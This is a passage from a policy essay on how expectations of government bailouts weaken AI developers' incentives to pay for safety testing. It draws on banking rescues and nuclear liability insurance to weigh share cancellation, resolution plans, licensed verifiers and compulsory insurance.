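Hett and Schmidt's price data showed that investors came to expect more rescues, although on either account a bank's owners might have concluded that rescue was now a matter of chance. After Bear Stearns, investors expected rescues mainly for other investment banks and the largest institutions. After Lehman, when the government went on to save other firms, they expected them across the financial sector. VoxEU's *Dumping Russia in 1998 and Lehman ten years later* compares the episode with the refusal to go on bailing out Russia, and argues that a government that refuses once and then resumes rescues wastes the credibility it gained.

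In the published version of their study, Hett and Schmidt report that expectations of rescue returned to their pre-crisis level after work began on the Dodd-Frank Act, the 2010 law meant to end "too big to fail". The legislation may have lowered these expectations when Lehman's failure had not, but the panic had also eased by then.

### What developers can work out for themselves

Firms can study what officials do, even if officials say nothing. Goodfriend and Lacker argue that investors eventually learn a central bank's real policy, and that each new kind of rescue makes them expect more. Dam and Koetter estimated German banks' chances of rescue from their finances and local politics, and a bank's managers could have made a similar estimate. Freixas cites a survey of 104 failing banks around the world, of which 73 were rescued. That 70 percent rate is just above the threshold in the worked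 example, though many bank rescues leave shareholders with little or nothing.

An AI developer has better evidence than most banks about whether the state would rescue it. There are only a few frontier developers, and each knows which hospitals, companies and government departments use its models and how quickly they could switch. It may know this better than the officials who would decide on a rescue. If the largest developer put its chance of rescue at 90 percent and a smaller but otherwise similar one put its own at 20 percent, the tests in the example would be worth $1.65 billion to the larger developer and $2.7 billion to the smaller one. Official silence about rescue would then restrain only the smaller developer. It would also help the larger one compete, because investors would see the larger company as safer.

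American officials have mostly refused a bailout outright. But if developers only half believe that refusal, they still have to guess how likely a rescue is, just as they would if officials had left the question open. A company can also try to make a rescue more likely, for example by seeking military contracts or designing its products so that customers would need months to replace them.

Developers could also become indispensable as a group. Nosal and Ordoñez discuss earlier research in which banks take the same risks because the state cannot let them all fail. AI developers that relied on the same monitoring software might share a flaw, and an accident that exposed it could leave no rival without the flaw to take over.

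Strategic restraint offers some protection against this, since no developer would want to be the first to fail. After a cyberattack by one company's AI agents, officials might well wait to see whether other companies' models had the same weakness. But luck matters far more in AI accidents than in the basic bank model. Suppose two developers each have a 1.5 percent chance of an accident. If one of them runs the tests and lowers its chance to 1 percent, the probability that it has the first accident, if either has one, falls from 50 percent to about 40 percent. In the model, a bank could cut its chance of failing first from 50 percent to zero by holding slightly more cash.

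Uncertainty can also make a crisis worse. Goodfriend and Lacker warn that investors who have relied on a central bank's help may all flee at once when they begin to doubt it. Customers and staff, including the engineers who keep its models under control, might leave a troubled AI developer in the same way. A government could reduce this danger by promising to keep essential services running without promising the owners any help.

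### Why safety rules should be predictable

Carelessness is less attractive to owners when a rescue is uncertain, because they may have to bear the loss, but more attractive when a penalty is uncertain, because they may escape it. In the earlier example with a regulator, the fear of an accident justified only $1.2 billion of a $2 billion precaution, so the threat of a halt costing $3 billion had to justify the other $0.8 billion. It does so only if *r*, the chance of a halt, is above about 27 percent.

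A regulator that kept developers uncertain about enforcement might persuade them for a while that *r* was higher than it was. But they could find out at little risk by skipping a minor test and seeing whether anyone reacted. They cannot test their chance of rescue without failing first, so ambiguity about enforcement is likely to fade sooner than ambiguity about rescue.

Unclear rules can also penalize careful firms. This further weakens the incentive to take precautions, because a penalty encourages care only to the extent that care makes the penalty less likely.

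Surprise inspections are a useful exception. Goodfriend and Lacker note that tax authorities choose whom to audit partly at random, and keep doing so because they have learned that evasion grows when they stop. Suppose a regulator can inspect 30 percent of model releases and halts any it finds without the precaution. If it announces which releases it will inspect, developers take the precaution only for those. If it chooses at random, any release without the precaution has a 30 percent chance of being halted, and developers take the precaution every time. The regulator can publish the rule, the penalty and the inspection rate, as long as it keeps the choice of releases secret.

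The BIS report similarly separated rescue from supervision. It recommended discretion over rescues, but clear standards for banks and corrective measures based at least partly on rules, to reduce political pressure for forbearance. Enoch (1997), in *Transparency and Ambiguity in Central Bank Safety Net Operations*, warns that ambiguity may counter moral hazard but also lead to excessive forbearance. It is hard to show that officials have been too lenient if nobody knows what they are supposed to do.

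A predictable rule has to be based on something a regulator can measure. Goodfriend and Lacker describe the Bank of New England, whose property loans went bad in the late 1980s. Regulators did not close it until January 1991, by which time the expected cost to the deposit insurer was about $2 billion. They had to act on the recorded value of the loans, and any decision to reduce that value could be challenged. A rule that halted an AI release when a model became "too dangerous" would be open to the same kind of challenge. A rule that required a named test before release would be easier to enforce, but it could miss dangers the test did not cover.

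Rules can also make a rescue less tempting. Chari and Kehoe show in *Bailouts, Time Inconsistency, and Optimal Regulation* that limiting how much firms borrow can remove a government's incentive to bail them out. A comparable rule for AI might require hospitals and other essential users to be able to switch quickly to another developer's model. If that reduced the public cost of a collapse from $100 billion to $5 billion, officials would be much less tempted to break a promise not to rescue the owners, so the owners would have more reason to believe it.

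## Attaching conditions to state support

A government that promises to keep essential AI services running must also decide what happens to their owners. It can keep a failed developer's models working for hospitals while cancelling the company's shares and dismissing its managers. Owners who expect this treatment gain nothing from a rescue even if it is certain, so officials do not need to leave them unsure whether one will happen.

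In the first worked example, the tests cost $2 billion and an accident would destroy $600 billion of equity. If the state always steps in after an accident and wipes out the shareholders, they still lose the $600 billion. They still pay for the tests, because the tests are still worth $3 billion to them.

The state could also leave the owners something. Suppose a rescue preserves the company's full value and lets the old owners keep shares worth *K*. The tests are then worth

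0.005 × ($600 billion − *K*)

to them, which exceeds $2 billion only if *K* is below $200 billion. The state would have to take more than two thirds of the company. When the US government rescued the insurer AIG in 2008, it took a stake of just under 80 percent. On those terms the tests would be worth $2.4 billion to the developer's owners, and they would pay for them.

In *After the AI Crash*, Ramzanali (2026) opposes any bailout of AI firms but argues that if the government gives relief, the public should get something of matching value, such as shares. The value of the tests to the owners depends heavily on the size of the state's stake. If the state took only 10 percent, the owners would lose $60 billion in an accident, and the tests would be worth $0.3 billion to them.

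Wiping out shareholders in a rescue only restores the incentive they would have had without one. They would still refuse the $4 billion precaution, because limited liability spares them from paying for all of the harm. After an accident that no state could reverse, there might be no company left to attach conditions to.

### What banking law has tried

Banking regulators have several tools for saving a bank's services without saving its owners. The 1991 US banking law requires them to intervene in stages as a bank's capital falls. A weak bank must submit a recovery plan and limit its growth. Once its tangible equity falls to 2 percent of its assets, regulators normally have 90 days to take it over. The aim is to act before the owners have nothing left to lose and start to gamble, as the insolvent thrifts did. Insurance companies face similar staged intervention, and Trout thinks it makes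 them careful sooner because they start to fear for their survival while they still have money.

The early triggers have a mixed record. They did not prevent heavy losses to the deposit insurer after 2008. Silicon Valley Bank still counted as well capitalised shortly before it failed in March 2023, because accounting rules let it exclude large bond losses when calculating its capital.

Since the 2010 reforms, the largest US banks have also had to write resolution plans, often called living wills, explaining how they could fail without public money. In 2016 regulators jointly rejected the plans of five of the eight most important banks as not credible, and the banks had to revise them. These reviews give regulators a reason to look before a crisis for obstacles such as a computer system that two subsidiaries share.

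A plan does not bind the government that approved it. Swiss officials had one for Credit Suisse, but in March 2023 they arranged a state-supported takeover by UBS instead. Shareholders received about 3 billion francs, while the holders of 16 billion francs of special bonds got nothing. European authorities had been stricter with Spain's Banco Popular in 2017, wiping out its shareholders and junior bondholders overnight and selling the bank to Santander for one euro. Depositors kept access to their money. Cancelling a failing bank's debts or turning them into shares is called a bail-in.

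Pay limits are meant to affect managers personally. Congress restricted bonuses at the banks it rescued in 2008, and several large banks hurried to repay the money, partly to escape the restrictions. The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 lets the FDIC recover up to two years' pay from executives who were substantially responsible for a failure, but only when it uses the act's special liquidation procedure. The FDIC did not use that procedure for the banks that failed in 2023.

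Deferred pay might have more effect at an AI developer. The manager in the worked example valued the tests at only $1.5 billion because half of their benefit would come after she had left. If she had to wait ten years for most of her bonus, and would lose it after a serious accident, she would have a reason to count more of that benefit.

### A resolution plan for an AI developer

The Open Markets Institute recommends ordinary bankruptcy for AI companies, by which it mainly means Chapter 11 of the US bankruptcy code. Chapter 11 lets a company keep operating while it restructures its debts and its creditors wait. The institute also points out that nearly every major US airline went bankrupt or sold itself to a larger rival in the years after the September 2001 attacks, despite federal aid, and concludes that the aid was wasted. Bankrupt airlines kept flying, which suggests that a service can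 continue after its owners lose their investment.

Creditors know roughly what an airline owns, but the law firm Morgan Lewis (2026) explains that it is hard to establish what a bankrupt AI company owns, because its code and data may depend on licensed components and other companies' infrastructure. Another law firm, Spencer Fane, contrasts this with the failure of a traditional software company, which lawyers have an established way of handling.

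A plan written for safety would also have to deal with dangers that do not concern a bankruptcy court, whose main task is to treat creditors fairly.

| What has to continue | How it could fail | What the plan would settle beforehand |
|---|---|---|
| Custody of the model weights | Someone copies them, or the highest bidder is careless | Who controls access, and who may buy them |
| Service to hospitals and other critical users | A cloud company cuts off a customer that cannot pay | Reserved cash, and supply contracts that survive a bankruptcy |
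| Security and monitoring | Staff leave when their shares become worthless | Retention pay, and who gives the staff orders |
| Control of unfinished models | Managers gamble on a hurried release | An automatic pause on training and release |

Model weights, the numbers a model learns in training, may be the hardest item to protect. Anyone with a copy and enough computers can run the model. A regulator can close a bank on Friday and reopen it on Monday with its accounts intact, but if a thief copied an AI developer's weights during a similar closure, the regulator could not undo the theft. *Who Can Say No?* (2026), a paper on who can stop a frontier developer, similarly notes that product recalls do not work for weights.

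The state would also have to time its intervention differently than it does for banks. A bank usually weakens before it fails, but a developer could be worth $600 billion when an accident happened, so a trigger based only on its finances would come too late. A plan might therefore use two triggers. The state could step in when a developer had less than a year's cash left, because the developer might then cut its security team or rush a release. It could also step in after a serious incident, regardless of the developer's finances.

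Most published proposals concern a financial crash. *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them* (Schneier and Sanders, 2026) comes closest to preserving the companies' work without rescuing their owners. If the two companies failed, public bodies like the national laboratories would take over their research, and regulated utilities would run their computers. Executives and investors would get no payout, so the plan would leave the owners' reasons for safety testing intact, even though it amounts to a promise that the state will step in.

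Schneier and Sanders also want to match pay to civil service levels and let dissatisfied staff leave. That could be dangerous in the first weeks, because the engineers who guard the weights and monitor the models could probably earn far more elsewhere. A safer rule would cancel the executives' shares and bonuses but pay security staff enough to stay. Schneier and Sanders do not say who would protect the weights during the transfer.

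Ramzanali suggests turning abandoned data centres into a public cloud, which could keep critical services running if a developer's private suppliers withdrew. Selling the failed company to a large rival with experienced security staff might be the simplest solution, but the Open Markets Institute wants regulators to forbid such sales. Wheeler (2026) warns in *How an AI bust can make Big AI bigger* that dominant firms could absorb their rivals in a crash. The sale would also make the next rescue more likely, because if only two developers remained, the government could hardly let either fail.

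*AI companies plot "day after" scenarios for public revolt* (Curi, 2026) reports that AI companies have started planning for a worst case. A plan that officials had reviewed would be more useful to the public than one designed to protect the company from public anger.

### Conditions set before anything goes wrong

Governments support developers in normal times too, through contracts, loans, access to public computers and, perhaps soon, shareholdings. They could make this support depend on outside testing, prompt reports of incidents and a duty to halt when a safeguard fails. Let *S* be the value of the support to the owners, *v* the chance that an inspector notices a skipped precaution, and *e* the chance that officials then withdraw the support. Owners will take the precaution when

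*c* < *d* × *B* + *v* × *e* × *S*.

The precaution in the earlier example with a regulator cost $2 billion, and fear of an accident justified spending only $1.2 billion. Suppose the developer expects $4 billion of profit from government contracts, and both *v* and *e* are 50 percent. The condition justifies spending another $1 billion, for a total of $2.2 billion, so the owners take the precaution. If the armed forces depend on the models and the owners think officials would cancel only one time in five, the condition adds just $0.4 billion. The total is then $1.6 billion, and the owners refuse.

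A smaller penalty can work better because officials are more willing to impose it. They could keep using the models they already have but buy nothing new until the developer passes its tests. If officials reliably did this and it cost the owners $2 billion, the condition would again add $1 billion.

Another weakness of conditions is that a contract binds only those who sign it, and a developer facing a halt that would set its work back by years can withdraw, restructure or move the work abroad. *Who Can Say No?* describes this weakness and concludes that lasting oversight will need laws with licences, compulsory reporting and sanctions. The Carnegie Endowment (2025), a think tank, recommends that such laws cover large developers as companies, rather than particular models or uses. A contract could also cover the whole company, because if its conditions applied only to the model the government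 was buying, the developer could be careless with the models it used internally.

#### Who checks

Someone has to check whether the developer has met the conditions of its support. CSIS's *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026) recommends that governments license independent organisations to do this. CSIS is a Washington think tank, and Fathom, the group that developed the idea, paid for the study. Illinois and New York already require outside audits of frontier developers, but neither state licenses the auditors or gives their findings any legal effect.

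A draft federal bill from June 2026 goes further. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue would have to hire a licensed verifier within a year and again every six months, and could face fines of up to $1 million a day for each violation. Even at the maximum rate, fines for a single violation would take about five and a half years to reach the $2 billion that the owners in the example save by skipping the tests, so the power to stop a release would matter more than the fines.

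CSIS reports the legal scholar Gabriel Weil's objection that developers who choose and pay their own verifiers may shop around for a lenient one, as banks did with credit rating agencies before 2008. CSIS replies that verifiers would need a public licence and that state bills bar their staff from owning shares in the companies they check. These rules reduce the problem, but a verifier with five possible clients would still be reluctant to lose one. A regulator could remove that pressure by assigning the verifiers itself.

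An Ohio bill would also presume that a verified developer was not liable for harms in the category checked. Victims could overcome this presumption only with strong evidence of serious misconduct, such as deceiving the verifier. The bill would thus give developers more state protection as a reward for passing verification, which could make them less careful if the verifier were lenient.

Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026), an advocacy group, proposes that the government itself confirm that a few large developers meet federal standards. Many of the methods and institutions needed for such checks are missing. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) reviewed OpenAI's proposal for federal rules and found that it covered the overriding of state laws in much more detail than the methods of measurement or the bodies that would carry out assessments. By October, the leading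 companies were setting up a national structure to govern themselves, according to VandeHei and Allen (2026).

#### Whether a dependent state would enforce them

The US government has shown that it will interrupt a developer's business. In June 2026, it restricted Anthropic's newest models and asked OpenAI to hold back GPT-5.6. ARI calls the result a de facto licensing scheme. Spencer Fane's *When the Models Move Faster Than the Rules* (2026) reports that officials negotiated the return of Anthropic's model, with commitments on both sides, and then missed their own deadline for a general framework.

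So the government can obtain conditions when it wants them, even from a company whose models it values. But it improvised these conditions after a release, and no developer could have known beforehand what it would accept. ARI notes that no law required a developer's safety practices to be adequate for the risks. The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic shows that officials can also use contracts to demand fewer safeguards. Conditions set by a public law, and identical for every developer, would be harder to reverse in a private negotiation.

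### How nuclear operators insure one another

Since 1957, the United States has attached conditions to one kind of protection, a cap on liability. Electricity companies would not build nuclear plants without insurance, and insurers would not offer it, so Congress passed the Price-Anderson Act. The law required operators to insure themselves, promised up to $500 million of public money for damage beyond that, and capped their total liability. After 1975, Congress gradually replaced the public money with contributions from the industry.

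The scheme now has two layers of private money, given here in 2024 figures:

- Each large plant carries $500 million of insurance from American Nuclear Insurers, a pool of insurance companies.
- If an accident costs more, every operator pays a retrospective premium, a bill that arrives only after an accident at any plant. It can reach about $160 million for each reactor the operator owns, spread over several years. With some 95 reactors, this layer holds about $15 billion.

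Nuclear operators owe nothing for damage above roughly $16 billion, and Congress has promised only to decide what to do about the rest. The Three Mile Island accident cost insurers about $71 million, and no accident has yet reached the second layer of coverage.

The two layers encourage care in different ways. American Nuclear Insurers employs nuclear engineers, inspects plants and charges more for those it considers riskier. Retrospective premiums are the same for careful and careless operators, but they give each operator a reason to watch the others. A company with ten reactors could owe $1.6 billion for an accident at another company's plant.

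Applying the same cap to a rich AI developer would be a mistake. If the owners in the first worked example could lose no more than $16 billion, and the company could otherwise carry on as before, the tests would be worth $80 million to them instead of $3 billion. The cap would make no difference to a start-up with $1 billion of assets, which could not pay $16 billion anyway.

Trout argues that a high enough limit on liability would reduce precautions only slightly, because companies stop adding them beyond a certain level of liability. In the example, the limit would have to be above $400 billion for the owners to keep paying for the tests.

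A liability cap is a better bargain if companies must buy insurance in return, rather than just complete paperwork. Fortune (2026) reports that when OpenAI backed a liability bill in Illinois, Anthropic objected that the law should not be a "get-out-of-jail-free card". Nuclear operators at least had to buy insurance and help pay for one another's accidents.

CSIS describes an AI version from a group of insurers and researchers. Private insurance would pay the first $500 million of losses and an industry pool would pay the next few tens of billions, with the federal government behind both. CSIS wants Congress to prepare the scheme but wait for better data on losses before using it. A $30 billion pool would cover 3 percent of the cost of the catastrophe in the worked example.

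### Compulsory insurance through a mutual

Trout proposes that the law require the few leading developers to insure against named catastrophes, such as attacks with biological weapons and failures of critical infrastructure. Each would need at least about $2 billion of cover from a financially strong insurer. A developer could not use an insurance company that it owns, known as a captive, because that insurer would not be independent enough to restrain it.

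He would prefer the developers to form a mutual, a non-profit insurer that belongs to its policyholders. If they refused, the government could make insurance companies create a joint pool, at higher prices. Nuclear operators use both arrangements for different risks. (Trout's employer, the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, sells AI insurance. He writes that he did the research before joining and that the company did not fund it.)

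An insurer covering up to $2 billion in losses would not ask for tests costing $2 billion just to reduce its own claims. If the tests cut the chance of a catastrophe by 0.5 percentage points, they would save the insurer only $10 million in expected claims, compared with an expected $3 billion for the owners.

The proposal is stronger because cover would be compulsory. A developer that could not get insurance would have to stop, so the insurer would have the same power as a regulator who can order a halt. A mutual would also give that power to companies with much more than $2 billion at stake. In the earlier example of five developers, one company's tests were worth $6 billion to its rivals' shareholders, and a mutual would let those rivals insist on the tests.

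Rivals could misuse this power, for instance by failing a competitor's model just before its release, or they could agree to be lax together. Trout warns that a single insurer for a whole industry may resist higher standards if courts judge negligence by normal industry practice, because each improvement by one policyholder would make the others easier to sue. He therefore favours strict liability, which doesn't require proof of fault. *Strict liability is gaining traction as an idea for forcing AI companies to take safety seriously* (Kahn, 2026) reports growing interest in this rule, but also warnings that it might not work and could curtail open-source development.

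#### Can insurers price the risk?

Daniel Schwarcz and Josephine Wolff, who criticize Trout's approach, doubt that insurers can tell how risky a particular AI developer is. They point to cyber insurance, where premiums depend more on a client's size and industry than on its precautions. Trout replies that even crude premiums would make a developer pay more as it used its models more widely, and that an insurer can demand specific safeguards without pricing them.

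His best historical evidence comes from nuclear power. A 1981 study calculated from insurers' premiums that they expected a serious accident about once in every 400 years of running a reactor, while a government report had estimated once in 20,000. The accident record later fitted the insurers' figure better. But reactors changed slowly, whereas a frontier model may be obsolete within a year. Insurers also completely failed to foresee the attacks of September 2001, which cost them $32.5 billion. Afterwards, Chicago's O'Hare airport had to pay more than 275 times as much for each dollar of terrorism cover.

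#### Will they offer enough cover?

Insurers are moving away from covering AI risks. CSIS cites a report that state regulators had approved more than 80 percent of insurers' requests to exclude AI damage from corporate policies. Specialist policies cover at most $25 million to $50 million per customer, and OpenAI reportedly has about $300 million of cover. Insurers told Trout that they might sell a few hundred million dollars of catastrophe cover at an annual premium of 6 to 10 percent of the sum insured, but that the market would probably fail for cover much above $500 million.

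The legal scholars Kenneth Abraham and Catherine Sharkey think such worries are exaggerated and expect an insurance market to develop, as it did for cyber risks. CSIS points out that the cyber market took about 20 years to develop. Trout's threat of a compulsory pool is meant to avoid that wait, though forcing insurers to sell cover would not make them better at judging AI models.

A mutual with five members would also be fragile. One catastrophe could use up its money, and the other four developers would have no valid insurance and would have to stop. If hospitals and the armed forces relied on those developers, the government would probably suspend the insurance requirement. Developers who foresaw this would take the insurer's threats less seriously. The law would therefore need to specify in advance how the mutual would refill its funds, perhaps through retrospective premiums.

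### Matching the instrument to the protection

Each instrument works best against a different kind of expected protection. The ranking below is based on the worked examples and the record in banking and nuclear power, because nobody has yet tried these instruments on an AI developer.

| What the developer expects | Strongest remedy | Next | Weak remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| A rescue of its owners | Cancel their shares | Take a large public stake | Limit managers' pay during the rescue |
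| A rescue of its lenders | Bail-in | Ordinary bankruptcy | Cancel the shares alone |
| Public relief for victims (charity hazard) | Recover the cost from the developer | Compulsory insurance, for harm it cannot pay for | A resolution plan |
| A cap on liability | Set the cap above what the developer could pay | Premiums that rise with risk | Flat retrospective premiums |
| Regulatory forbearance | A halt that the law triggers automatically | An insurer that can refuse cover | Conditions in a contract the state cannot do without |

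Cancelling shares should be the first condition attached to a bailout because it works even if nobody can measure how careful the developer was. An automatic halt addresses forbearance, which cancelling shares does not, but it depends on tests that detect the danger and inspectors the developer cannot choose.
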